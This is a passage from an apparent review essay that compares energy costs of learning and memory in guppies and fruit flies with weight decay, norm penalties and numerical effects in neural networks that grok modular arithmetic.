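Researchers also disagree about what the fish gained. Large-brained females did better in a test of numerical learning, but Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that this showed an effect of brain size on learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In the seventh generation, brain size did not predict how 96 females learned when the rewarded option kept switching. But *A larger brain confers a benefit* found that large-brained males were better at learning their way to a female, and *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found an advantage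 for large-brained females living with predators. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* found that males with larger brains also had more developed sexual traits, which is hard to reconcile with a simple energy budget, where a fixed supply of energy should force a choice between the two.

A larger brain needs more energy from birth, before the guppy has learned anything. The selection experiment can therefore show the burden of extra brain tissue, but not whether that burden grows as the fish learns more.

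### The cost of using an ability

Mery and Kawecki's 2004 experiment was designed to separate the effects of using a learning ability from the effects of having it. They divided flies from five lines selected for learning over 57 generations, and from five unselected lines, between two cages. In one cage, the flies had to learn to avoid pineapple containing quinine one day and orange containing quinine the next, for 24 days. The other cage had the same fruits without quinine. Both groups spent their nights on plain jelly with a little yeast, which probably left them somewhat short of food.

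If learning itself uses resources, only the good learners in the first cage should lay fewer eggs, and on average this is what happened. From about day 12, these flies laid fewer eggs than flies of the same lines that had nothing to learn. The unselected lines laid as many eggs with the training as without it, so quinine alone did not explain the drop. Among flies that received no training, good learners laid as many eggs as the others.

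The five lines varied a lot around this average. The decline was statistically clear in only two of them, and one showed no sign of it. Over the last six days, the lines that still learned well had lost the most eggs, with a correlation of −0.93, but a correlation across five lines is fragile.

Mery and Kawecki also consider explanations that do not involve energy. A fly that had learned to avoid both fruits might hold its eggs back because neither seemed suitable. In that case, the most confused lines should have learned worse and laid fewer eggs, but the lines that laid fewer eggs learned better. The good learners might also have become more sensitive to quinine, though they were better at learning about sugar rewards too. An energy cost fits the results best of the three, but Mery and Kawecki acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that flies divert resources from eggs to learning.

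### Memory in starving flies

Fruit flies have two kinds of memory that can link a smell to an electric shock for a day or more. Long-term memory requires new proteins, forms after several training sessions with rests in between, and lasts for up to a week. Anaesthesia-resistant memory needs no new proteins, forms even without rests between sessions, and fades within days. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2005) found that forming a long-term memory shortened flies' survival without water, from about 26 to 22 hours in females. Forming an anaesthesia-resistant memory had no detectable effect.

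In *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* (2013), Plaçais and Preat starved flies for 21 hours and then trained them to remember a smell, with rests between sessions, which would normally produce long-term memory. The flies still remembered the smell a day later. A drug that blocks protein production weakened the memories of fed flies but not those of starved flies, and a drug that interferes with anaesthesia-resistant memory did the reverse. The starved flies had evidently switched from long-term memory to anaesthesia-resistant memory, which fades.

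The switch depends on two pairs of neurons that release dopamine. Slow waves of activity in these neurons allow long-term memory to form in fed flies, but the waves were largely absent in starved flies. Plaçais and Preat gave some flies a heat-sensitive channel in these neurons and one further pair, then activated the neurons with a minute of warm air after each training session. The starved flies formed long-term memories again, but their survival time without food and water was about 30% shorter than that of flies with the same training and no activation. Activating the neurons did not shorten survival in untrained flies or in flies that received the smells and shocks separately. These controls strongly suggest that forming the memory shortened survival.

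Hunger does not stop all learning that uses a lot of energy. Flies can form a long-term memory of a smell paired with sugar after a single session, but only if they are hungry. Plaçais and Preat suggest that the food a fly finds using this memory provides more energy than forming the memory uses. Starved flies can also draw on other fuels. Silva, Mantha and colleagues (2022), in *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory*, found that during starvation, neurons in the memory centre support memories of shocks by burning ketone bodies, which neighbouring cells make from fat.

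Memory that fades also takes energy. Pavlowsky, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal fatty acid oxidation fuels memory after intensive learning in Drosophila*, measured how fast neurons in the memory centre used ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. After training without breaks, these neurons used ATP faster than those of flies that had received smells and shocks separately, and they burned fatty acids to produce it. The survival experiments therefore show only that long-term memory takes more energy than memory that fades.

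Plaçais and Preat's flies are the clearest case of an animal learning differently because it is short of energy. They still learn to avoid one particular smell, but the memory is less durable. The nearest equivalent in the two-circuit model is the fall in the total logit under a stronger penalty, where the network fits its data less firmly. Nothing in these experiments corresponds to the change from a memorising circuit to a generalising one, because the flies do not replace a list of smells with a rule about which ones are dangerous.

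### The energy needed for one more memory

Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, use the fly experiments to work out how much energy a single memory takes. A fly uses about 7 millionths of a watt, and forming a long-term memory shortens its survival by about 4.5 hours, or 16,200 seconds, so

energy per memory ≈ 0.000007 watts × 16,200 seconds ≈ 0.11 joules

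This is nearly a fifth of what the fly uses in a day. A second estimate comes from the extra sugar flies drink after learning, which provides about 0.04 joules, or 0.02 after losses in converting it to ATP. Girard and colleagues settle on roughly 0.1 joules. They guess that the fly stores about ten bits of information, which gives 0.01 joules per bit.

Both estimates are very rough. The extra sugar intake has a standard deviation of 0.16 joules, four times the average. The survival estimate assumes that flies die when their energy runs out, but Mery and Kawecki's flies had no water and may have died of thirst. If so, the lost hours can't be converted into joules this way.

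The estimate for flies is also hard to reconcile with the model of the human brain. In González-Forero's model, learning takes 250 megajoules per terabyte, or about 0.00003 joules per bit, which is about 300 times less than the estimate for flies. At the flies' rate, learning the 4.1 terabytes that the model allows a human brain would take as much energy as the brain uses in about 800 years. The model's terabytes are only nominal, so this does not refute the model, but it suggests that multiplying the energy a fly uses to form its first memory by the number of things an animal knows gives a meaningless answer.

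Whether a second memory would cost as much as the first is the question that matters most for the comparison with grokking, and Girard and colleagues leave it open. If two memories took twice the energy, most of it would probably go into changing synapses, the connections between neurons. Otherwise it might go into activity across the whole brain, such as replaying the experience, or into changes elsewhere in the body. Known synaptic processes account for very little. By the paper's figures, changing 1,000 synapses for an hour takes about 9 billionths of a joule, which is ten million times too small. (The paper describes the gap as a factor of a thousand, but its own numbers imply the larger one.)

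Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum (2024), in *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, write out two possibilities for simulated flies, where Δw is the change in the strength of a connection:

- energy = c × (sum of |Δw| over the connections), so a larger change uses more energy
- energy = d whenever any connection changes, however small the change

With the first formula, only the first few lessons use much energy, because the connections change less once the fly knows what to expect. With the second, every further lesson uses the full amount, and the simulated flies die much sooner. Jiang and colleagues know of no experiment that distinguishes between the formulas.

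Both formulas correspond to norms, as weight decay does, but they measure changes to the connections rather than the size of the connections. If a connection goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there for 1,000 steps, the fly in Jiang and colleagues' model uses energy once, when the connection changes, while weight decay acts on the connection at all 1,000 steps. The fly experiments mainly concern the energy used to form a memory, so they correspond to the learning cost E_k in the brain model rather than the memory cost B_k.

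The best support for the idea that keeping a memory takes energy comes from theory. In the synapse model in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory* (2019), the energy a memory needs grows in proportion to how long it lasts. If real synapses behave this way, an animal with a larger number of lasting memories would use more energy for as long as it kept them, much as a memorising circuit needs a larger weight norm to store more examples. Girard and colleagues propose measuring energy use while varying the number of associations that flies learn. To test for this continuing energy use, the measurements would have to go on for days after training, when the flies were only keeping memories and no longer forming them.

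## Experiments that vary the data, the weight decay and the norm

It is easy to measure how a network's parameter norm depends on the number of answers it stores, whereas measuring how much more energy an animal needs to keep ten memories instead of one would be hard. Researchers choose how many answers the network has to store, train it until it settles, and add up its squared parameters. They can also change the weight decay while leaving everything else alone, or hold the norm at a value they choose.

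### The norm of a stored answer

According to the efficiency account, a memorising circuit needs more norm to produce the same logit as D grows, while a generalising circuit does not. To test this, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of the two circuits. They produced pure memorisers by giving every training pair a random answer, which left no rule to find, and assumed that all the norm at the end of training served memorisation. They produced pure generalisers by training on large sets of correct sums and kept only networks in which the trigonometric pattern accounted for more than 95% of the logits.

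They varied D, λ and the random seed, and recorded the norm and the logit of the right answer for each run. Runs with stronger weight decay also end up with smaller logits, which would make a direct comparison of norms misleading, so they sorted the runs into six bands by logit and compared norms within each band. The norm rose with D among the memorisers but stayed flat among the generalisers.

This is the most direct evidence for the account, since it measures the quantity the theory is about. But the results varied widely. Networks with different seeds can use different frequencies, and some frequencies probably need more norm than others. With all seeds pooled, the generalisers showed no visible link between norm and logit. The link appeared only among runs with the same seed and the same D. The memorisers varied even more, and the best of them were more efficient than the generalisers.

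Training on random answers may also exaggerate the norm that memorisation requires. In real addition, a + b and b + a have the same answer, so a network can store one answer for both, which it can't do when the answers are random. If circuits that memorise real addition use this shortcut, they need less norm than the networks trained on random answers, and the break-even point lies at a larger D.

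Varma and colleagues examined one ordinary grokking run that does not quite fit the idea that norm moves from one circuit to the other. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the norm fell while the logits of both circuits rose. Training was apparently making both circuits more efficient, perhaps by removing useless parameters, whereas in the two-circuit model each circuit's efficiency is fixed.

### Taking examples away

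Varma and colleagues call it ungrokking when a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising because its training set has become too small. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training them on a small subset. In one set of 70 runs, the subsets ranged from 390 to 1,494 sums. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

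The networks gave wrong answers to sums that they had previously trained on and answered correctly. Networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, but there was no new task here. This is hard to explain unless something in training pushed the networks away from the rule, and the norm penalty is the obvious candidate.

Varma and colleagues also tested a more surprising prediction, that the threshold should not depend on λ. They repeated the experiment with a range of weight decays, and the curves of final accuracy against dataset size almost coincided. They found the same for most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tried.

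In the same 70 runs, Varma and colleagues estimated how much of the right answer's logit came from each circuit. The ratio of the generalising share to the memorising share rose steadily with D, as the theory requires, but by a startling amount: about six orders of magnitude. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that every stored answer adds equally to the memorising circuit's P² and that κ is 1.2. The ratio then grows as D^(3/2), which gives only a 7.5-fold rise between 390 and 1,494 examples. Under the same assumption about stored answers, the general formula is

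ratio ∝ D^(κ/(2 − κ))

A millionfold rise over this range requires an exponent of about 10, and so a κ of about 1.8. Real networks may therefore be much closer to the point where the more efficient circuit produces the whole logit. The estimates are rough because, as Varma and colleagues warn, their method attributes some of the logit from memorisation to the generalising circuit.

### Networks that learn part of the rule

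Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. In theory, either one circuit could then produce all of the output, or the network could settle on a mixture of the two and answer only some new sums correctly. Varma and colleagues call the second outcome semi-grokking.

They looked for partial generalisation by training 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six ended with clear partial generalisation, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy. Six out of 200 is not many, and finding none would not have refuted the theory. But a steep ratio like the one above would make partial generalisation rare, because a small difference in efficiency between seeds could push a network towards either memorising or generalising fully.

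Many more runs stalled partway for a while. One network with 1,532 training examples reached 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Nanda and colleagues' network needed only about 14,000 epochs with two and a half times as many examples.

Varma and colleagues suspect that a network in this position finds several generalising circuits one after another, each more efficient but slower to learn than the last. This would explain the plateaus, but it complicates a theory that relies on a clear gap between one efficient group of circuits and one inefficient group. They ran the experiment only on modular addition, and they could not explain why the same network's test loss later rose again.

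### A threshold that depends on the starting point

Networks that started with random parameters reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that already had the rule fell to about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If there were a single critical dataset size, both kinds of network would generalise partially at the same size. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

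For the runs on reduced datasets, they also compared the final training loss from the two starting points. In every case, the networks that started with the rule ended with the lower loss, so the networks that started from scratch had not found the best available solution. This suggests that the lower figure, 800 to 1,000, is closer to the true break-even point, and that the higher one partly reflects how hard the rule is to find.

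The network result shows that efficiency can be enough to keep a solution without being enough to produce it. An animal population could be stuck in the same way. A general ability might be worth the energy it uses once it existed, yet never evolve because no intermediate steps lead to it.

Other estimates of the critical size mostly depend on how long the researchers trained their networks. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the threshold at 25% of all pairs and describe generalisation below it as impossible, but they trained for at most 30,000 epochs. Varma and colleagues' network with 1,532 examples, 12% of all pairs, generalised perfectly after 18 million epochs. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, all ten networks in one comparison grokked when trained on 20% of the sums modulo 97.

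Singh and colleagues also got networks to generalise below their threshold. With 20% of the sums modulo 107, ordinary training failed with or without weight decay. But networks generalised quickly when they also learned to match the output probabilities of a network that had grokked addition modulo 113, even without weight decay and with a rising norm. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence against explanations based on norm. The evidence is weak because the grokked network's probabilities contain information about addition that the answers alone do not, so the learner no longer has to find the rule by itself.

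In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), a network trained on close to the critical amount of data for modular addition memorised within 500 steps and generalised at around 3,500. With more data, it also generalised at around 500 steps, so the delay disappeared. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that wider networks generalise with less data. This could fit the efficiency account if width reduced the weight norm needed for the rule relative to the list, but wider networks might just find the rule sooner. Accuracy at the end of training can't distinguish between these explanations.

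### Too little weight decay and too much

Changing λ doesn't move the ungrokking threshold, but it strongly affects whether a network groks within a given number of steps. The model in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* has only 11,856 parameters. It trained on 80 of the 100 possible sums modulo 10, and counted as having grokked if its accuracy on the other 20 reached 70%. The success rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at λ = 0.1 and 0% at λ = 1.

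The rise to 90% and the fall to zero are real, but the difference between 20% and 27% could easily be chance. The paper describes ten runs for each value, which can't produce a rate of 27%. That figure matches 81 successes in 300 runs from another of its experiments. With a stricter criterion of 80% accuracy, the rates are 20%, 17%, 70% and 0%. These networks also barely grokked in the usual sense, since at λ = 0.1 they generalised soon after memorising.

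Several other sweeps from 2026 give a similar picture, with very different values of λ:

| Network and training method | Weak decay | Every run grokked | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered network, SGD (*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*) | 0 of 3 at 0.00001, 1 of 3 at 0.00005 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0 of 3 at 0.002 |
| Transformer, AdamW (same study) | 0 of 3 at 0.01 | 0.1 to 5 | No failure found |
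| Transformer, AdamW (Truong and colleagues) | 0 of 10 at 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 | 3 of 10 at 2, 0 of 10 at 5 |
| Layered network, Adam (Sager and colleagues) | None at 0 | All values above 0, up to 0.003 | None at 0.01 |

The networks with weak weight decay that failed to grok mostly did so because training stopped too soon. For the layered network under SGD, the average delay multiplied by the weight decay λ was 22 at λ = 0.0001, 23 at 0.0005 and 25 at 0.001. If the product stays near 22, the delay at 0.00001 should be about 2.2 million steps, but the researchers stopped at 400,000. At 0.00005 it should be about 440,000, and the one network that grokked there took 388,000. The transformer in the same study would have needed about 2 million steps at λ = 0.01, five times the limit.

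The same pattern appears when a network has more to learn. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at once. They never grokked without weight decay. With it, they learned addition after an average of 98,000 steps at λ = 0.1, 45,000 at 0.2, 28,000 at 0.3, 16,000 at 0.5 and 13,000 at 1. Xu sees a change of regime near λ = 0.3, but the number of steps times λ falls only from 9,800 to 8,100 between 0.1 and 0.5, which looks more like one smooth relationship. That relationship does not hold at λ = 1, the highest value Xu tried, where the product is 13,300.

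More data can partly make up for weak decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) analyzed 356 runs statistically and found that λ had less effect on the time to grok when the training set covered more of the task.

When weight decay is too strong, networks fail for a different reason. At λ = 0.002, double the best value, the layered network under SGD could not fit its training data within 60,000 steps. Sager and colleagues' networks could not fit theirs at λ = 0.01. In the tiny model at λ = 1, the best accuracy on new sums averaged 2%, below the 10% expected from guessing a digit at random, so the model had probably not learned to answer with a digit.

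The weight decay at which this happens varies widely, even between transformers that use AdamW. One kept grokking at λ = 5, while another failed in most runs at λ = 2. The two differed in width and amount of data, and nobody has isolated the cause. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) reports the sequence of memorisation, grokking and collapse in transformers with between 0.82 million and 85 million parameters, so the sequence is not limited to the smallest models.

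The comparison between weight decay and food scarcity holds up reasonably well at the end of these curves where weight decay is very strong. A network under such a strong penalty cannot build the circuits that would lower its loss, much as an animal in González-Forero and colleagues' model cannot feed a brain if its environment is too harsh for skill to bring in enough food.

The evidence is weaker for the first half, the claim that moderate scarcity makes the efficient solution win where abundance would have let the wasteful one survive. In most of these sweeps, abundance only delayed the change, and in the ungrokking experiments λ showed no effect on which circuit won in the end. Success peaks at intermediate λ partly because researchers stop training after a fixed number of steps. Evolution also has limited time, since environments change and populations die out, but that is a separate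 argument from efficiency.

### Holding the norm fixed

A sweep over λ changes the norm and the penalty together, so it can't show which of them affects the time to grok. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues intervened in training to separate the two. Their small layered network had no normalisation layers and learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the pairs. Without intervention, at λ = 1, the network grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. This value hardly changed with the amount of training data or the learning rate, a consistency that had led some researchers to think a network must reach a critical norm before it can generalise.

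Truong and colleagues let the network memorise. Then, after every training step, they multiplied all the weights by whatever number brought the norm back to a chosen value. Networks grokked at every value they tried in this task:

| Norm held at | Median steps to grok | Relative to the usual norm | Two-circuit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1 | 1 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
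| 71.0 | 27,925 | 6.8 | 15 |

There is no critical norm in this range. A norm about 50% larger made grokking about 19 times slower. Raising the learning rate eightfold changed the grokking time by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm.

The rescaling also cancels weight decay almost completely. Decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, and the rescaling reverses this, leaving only a 0.1% change in the relative size of the gradient step. These networks in effect had a fixed limit on the norm instead of a penalty, and they still grokked, as the equivalence between penalties and limits would suggest.

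The last column of the table applies Varma and colleagues' two-circuit formulas to this experiment. With a larger norm, the memorising circuit can produce a larger logit and fit the training data better, which leaves a smaller gradient for the generalising circuit to grow on. The calculation assumes that the generalising circuit's growth time is inversely proportional to that gradient. It uses the simulation's original settings, in which memorisation alone reaches a logit of 7.4. The gradient falls roughly exponentially as the logit rises, which would explain why the time to grok rises so steeply with the norm.

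The close match in the first and third rows is partly luck, since Varma and colleagues chose those settings by hand and a smaller memorising logit would give a weaker effect. The model also overshoots by a factor of two at the highest norm. Still, it provides a possible explanation for the delay that does not depend on crossing a threshold.

To test whether the constant rescaling itself caused the delay, Truong and colleagues used it to hold the norm at its usual value, and the network took about as long to grok as an unconstrained one. They also rescaled the weights once and then left the network alone. This changed the time to grok by at most about 15%, because training soon brought the norm back. The time to grok therefore depends on the norm over a long stretch of training.

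They accept that holding the norm low looks just like using stronger weight decay. For high norms, they claim the delay is due to the norm itself, because no setting of λ leads a network to grok at such norms. The runs used for comparison all had λ between 1 and 8. Elsewhere in the paper, networks with λ = 0.3 grok at a norm of about 63, so weaker decay does reach at least the lower part of the high-norm range.

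Training time again mattered. Truong and colleagues had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. At a norm of 71, no network grokked within 20,000 steps, but every network did when given 160,000. When they held the norm of a network learning addition modulo 31 at 15% below the usual value, it memorised its data but did not grok in the training time allowed. They suspect that the rule needs some minimum norm. A network below that minimum would be the closest parallel in these experiments to an animal with too little energy to support an ability.

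The effect of the norm depends on the network's design. In an attention model without normalisation layers, raising the norm from 15% below its usual value to 15% above it increased the time to grok about 100-fold, from 718 to 73,966 steps. With those layers, a high norm in any one group of weights roughly doubled the time at most. For sparse parity, holding the norm high had no effect beyond those of weaker weight decay.

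The experiment establishes that the norm influences when a network groks, at least if the network's outputs depend on the overall size of its weights. It provides much less evidence about why the network ends up with the rule, because Truong and colleagues fixed the total norm but let training divide it between circuits, and did not intervene on the circuits. The evidence that efficiency determines the division still comes mainly from changing the data.

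### Removing the penalty after grokking

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports an experiment that switched off weight decay after a network had generalised on a task based on nested brackets. The network remained accurate without weight decay. When weight decay stayed on, the norm kept shrinking and the network kept changing how it encoded bracket depth. The paper concludes that weight decay drives this later compression, not generalisation.

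The second part does not follow. The network had already generalised when the experiment began, so the result cannot show what made it generalise. The efficiency account also does not predict that the rule should vanish when the penalty does. Removing the penalty removes the pressure to keep the more efficient circuit but adds no obvious pressure to abandon it.

Over longer training, weight decay may still help a network keep the rule it has learned. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a layered network without weight decay grokked and later lost its accuracy on new examples, while an otherwise identical network with λ = 0.01 kept it. But weight decay does not always prevent this loss. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* describes a similar late collapse whose course depends on λ.

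### Tests outside arithmetic

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Researchers study it by giving small transformers a series of labeled items, followed by one more item to label. If the same item appeared earlier in the series, the network can copy its label. It can also ignore the series and use a label stored in its parameters, which is called in-weights learning. Copying is the more general method because it works for items that weren't in the training data.

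*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that when such networks trained for much longer than the 500,000 steps of earlier work, they first learned to copy and then slowly lost the ability as in-weights learning took over. They moved from a general method to stored answers, which is the reverse of grokking. This happened even when the series always contained the answer, and the training loss kept falling throughout.

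Varma and colleagues discuss the finding and report that the change happened without weight decay, while in-context learning remained strong with it. They suggest that copying is the more efficient circuit when the dataset is large enough, so a norm penalty favors it. The direction of the effect fits this explanation, but it is a hypothesis, and they did not measure how much norm the two methods need.

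Later work complicates this example. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the method that replaces copying still uses the series. The network uses its stored knowledge to choose among the labels that appear there. The two methods coexist for millions of training examples and help each other as well as compete, whereas in the two-circuit model they interact only through their shared loss and the norm they use. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), in-context learning weakened in some settings but never disappeared, and in some synthetic tasks it may not fade at all. The paper suggests that the difficulty of each method matters. Weight decay is therefore at most one of several influences on which method lasts.

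There is even less evidence for the pretraining of large language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in ten checkpoints, or copies saved during training, of a model called OLMoE. It compared the model's loss on text from its training data with its performance on test questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist subjects. This comparison can show whether some abilities appear long after the model has learned the relevant text, but not whether weight decay is responsible, because all the checkpoints come from a single training run. Showing that would take several pretraining runs that differ only in λ, or only in how many examples of the same rule the training text contains.

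## Experiments with no norm penalty or a different one

If a penalty on norm causes grokking, a network trained with λ = 0 should memorise its training data and never generalise. Many networks do this, including those of Nanda and colleagues. But Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay, and researchers have since found other ways to produce grokking without it, sometimes while the norm rises. These results rule out a falling norm as a necessary cause. They are weaker evidence against the efficiency argument, because a network can produce more logit per unit of norm even as its total norm grows.

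### Learning signals that round to zero

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues offer a different reason why networks without weight decay rarely grok. After fitting its training data, such a network keeps lowering its loss by scaling up its logits until the computer's arithmetic fails.

Let m be the margin by which the right answer leads all the wrong answers combined, so that the loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). With 112 wrong answers tied, m is the gap between the logits minus log 112 (about 4.7). Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, and the next such number above 1 is roughly 1.00000012. Adding less than half of that difference to 1 gives exactly 1. At m = 16, e⁻ᵐ is 0.00000011, which is large enough to change the sum, but at m = 17 it is only 0.00000004, so the sum rounds to 1 and the computed loss is exactly zero.

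The gradient for the right answer's logit becomes zero at the same point. Its formula is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1, which should be −0.00000004 at m = 17 but is computed as 0. The difference matters with Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent size, so a tiny gradient can still produce a step of normal length but a zero gradient cannot. In plain gradient descent, the difference would hardly matter.

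Prieto and colleagues trained layered networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and counted the training examples whose signal had rounded to zero. With large training sets, the networks began to generalise but stopped when the rounding set in. They got further with 64-bit numbers and less far with 16-bit numbers. When the networks trained on 40% of the pairs, the rounding set in before test accuracy had improved at all. In another run, the researchers cut off the signal for the right answers at epoch 6,000 in a network that was on its way to generalising. The network stopped progressing, so losing this signal is enough to prevent grokking.

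They then replaced the exponential in the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, with a function that grows much more slowly, equal to x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. They call the result StableMax. With it, networks grokked at λ = 0 on modular addition, sparse parity and a small set of handwritten digits, while their norms rose substantially. The final weights of the addition network concentrated on a few frequencies, much as in networks that grok with weight decay. The trigonometric circuit therefore probably does not need weight decay to form.

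StableMax changes more than the rounding, though. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 and a single wrong answer has −10. Under the ordinary softmax, doubling both logits cuts the wrong answer's share of the probability by a factor of about 500 million. Under StableMax, the factor is less than 4. StableMax therefore changes the training objective, and a network that groks under it might do so because of the new objective rather than the change in rounding.

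StableMax does not always make up for missing weight decay. Singh and colleagues trained transformers with it on 30% of the sums modulo 107. The networks grokked after around 6,000 steps with weight decay, but had not grokked after 15,000 steps without it. The paper concludes that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors. This comparison suggests that weight decay does more than that, since StableMax should already have prevented those errors.

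### Stopping the logits from growing

Avoiding the rounding lets a network grok, but the delay remains. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to the scaling itself. Enlarging all the parameters together scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. They found that after the networks had fit their training data, the updates to the last layers pointed largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9.

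To remove this part of the gradient g, they subtracted its projection onto the parameters:

g′ = g − [(θ · g) / (θ · θ)] θ

With this change and no weight decay, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, without the long delay that characterises grokking. A layered network learning addition also generalised sooner with this change than with the best weight-decay setting tested.

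This result may still be compatible with explanations based on norm, because a step at right angles to θ barely changes its norm. By Pythagoras, a step of length 0.1 takes a norm of 10 to 10.0005. Under plain gradient descent, the method therefore works almost like a fixed limit on the norm. The network can then lower the loss only by getting better logits from the same norm, which favours the rule according to the efficiency argument. This also fits with the norm clamp of Truong and colleagues, under which networks grokked sooner when the norm was held lower.

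How easily a network can memorise also matters. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of a separate symbol, training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation. The new code gave the network far fewer input dimensions for telling the training examples apart. On an efficiency account, memorisation would then require a larger weight norm, but nobody has measured the norms to confirm this.

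### An exact loss

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed the rounding error without changing the loss. They rewrote the learning signal for the right answer as

−e⁻ᵐ / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This equals the usual formula algebraically but never subtracts 1 from a number close to 1. At m = 17 the denominator still rounds to 1, but the numerator doesn't round to 0, so the result is the correct −0.00000004. The formula works until m reaches about 88, where e⁻ᵐ becomes too small to store even by itself. With the usual formula, the signal disappears at about 16.6.

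The usual formula also causes sudden jumps in the loss, known as slingshots. While the signals are zero, Adam's record of their recent size shrinks. If a few examples then fall back below the threshold, their signals return, and Adam divides them by this now very small record and takes a huge step.

Barron and colleagues trained two-layer networks without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97. With both the standard and the exact loss, test accuracy climbed to 61% by around step 1,250, when the margin reached the threshold. Rounding in the standard loss then caused a jump that cut test accuracy to 23%, while the network with the exact loss reached 85%. On a³ + b, a similar jump took the standard network from 60% to 21%. Much of the generalisation in these experiments came without any norm penalty.

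With weight decay, the exact loss helped less because there was less error to correct. On addition modulo 31 at λ = 1, it still led to faster grokking than the standard loss with all five random seeds, and average test accuracy was 100%, compared with 94% for the standard loss.

### The balance between decay and Adam's constant

In the runs with weight decay, the margin stopped growing at about 18 even with the exact loss. Barron and colleagues trace this to a constant that programmers include in Adam to avoid dividing by zero. At each step, AdamW changes a parameter θ by

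−η · [ḡ / (√v + ε) + λθ]

where ḡ is a running average of the gradient g, v is a running average of its square, and ε is the constant, typically 10⁻⁸. If the parameter has stopped changing, ḡ equals g, √v equals the size of g, and the bracket must be zero. The two terms then have equal size:

|g| / (|g| + ε) = λ|θ|

As long as λ|θ| is well below 1, this requires a gradient much smaller than ε, and approximately

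|g| ≈ ελ|θ|

Once a network has fit its data, its gradients shrink in proportion to e⁻ᵐ. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

m ≈ log(1/ε)

apart from terms that depend on λ and the parameters and vary much less. The learning rate η drops out. For ε = 10⁻⁸ the predicted margin is 18.4, slightly above the threshold of 16.6 for 32-bit numbers, so the standard loss runs into trouble just before the network would have settled.

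The measurements on addition modulo 31 agree closely with the prediction:

| ε | Predicted margin | Margin, exact loss | Test accuracy, exact loss | Margin, standard loss | Test accuracy, standard loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 | 100.0% | 13.0 | 94.3% |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 | 99.6% | 15.1 | 96.4% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 | 99.0% | 12.7 | 96.5% |

Without weight decay, nothing balances the gradient, and the margin keeps rising past log(1/ε). If ε is zero, the first term always has size 1, so a parameter can settle only at size 1/λ, the limit that Xie and Li derived for AdamW.

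The balance depends on the product ελ, so making either ε or λ ten times larger would lower the margin by about 2.3 if the parameters stay the same. This means that ε, a safeguard against division by zero, affects the final logits as much as the penalty does. An animal's energy budget has no obvious counterpart to this.

The result also limits what we can infer from the two-circuit simulation about networks trained with AdamW. Near the balance point, a setting of λ = 1 acts like an ordinary norm penalty of only 10⁻⁸. If the simulation used that value instead of 0.005, its memorising logit would grow to about 20 instead of 7.4, and the leftover incentive for the generalising circuit would fall from 0.063 to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Plain gradient descent would take far too long to learn the rule from a signal that weak. Adam amplifies weak signals, which is probably why real networks still learn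 the rule.

### How much of the effect is arithmetic

These findings suggest a rival explanation for why weight decay helps. Shrinking the parameters brings the margins back below the point where the learning signal disappears, so the network can continue to learn. On this reading, weight decay helps by preventing a numerical failure, and the lower norm is incidental. Prieto and colleagues consider preventing this failure one of weight decay's two main roles, along with counteracting the scaling of the logits.

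The first role has no metabolic counterpart, because the energy a brain uses does not restore a learning signal lost to rounding. The second is closer to biology, but the comparison is still awkward because it would require an animal that could keep improving its score by doing the same things more forcefully.

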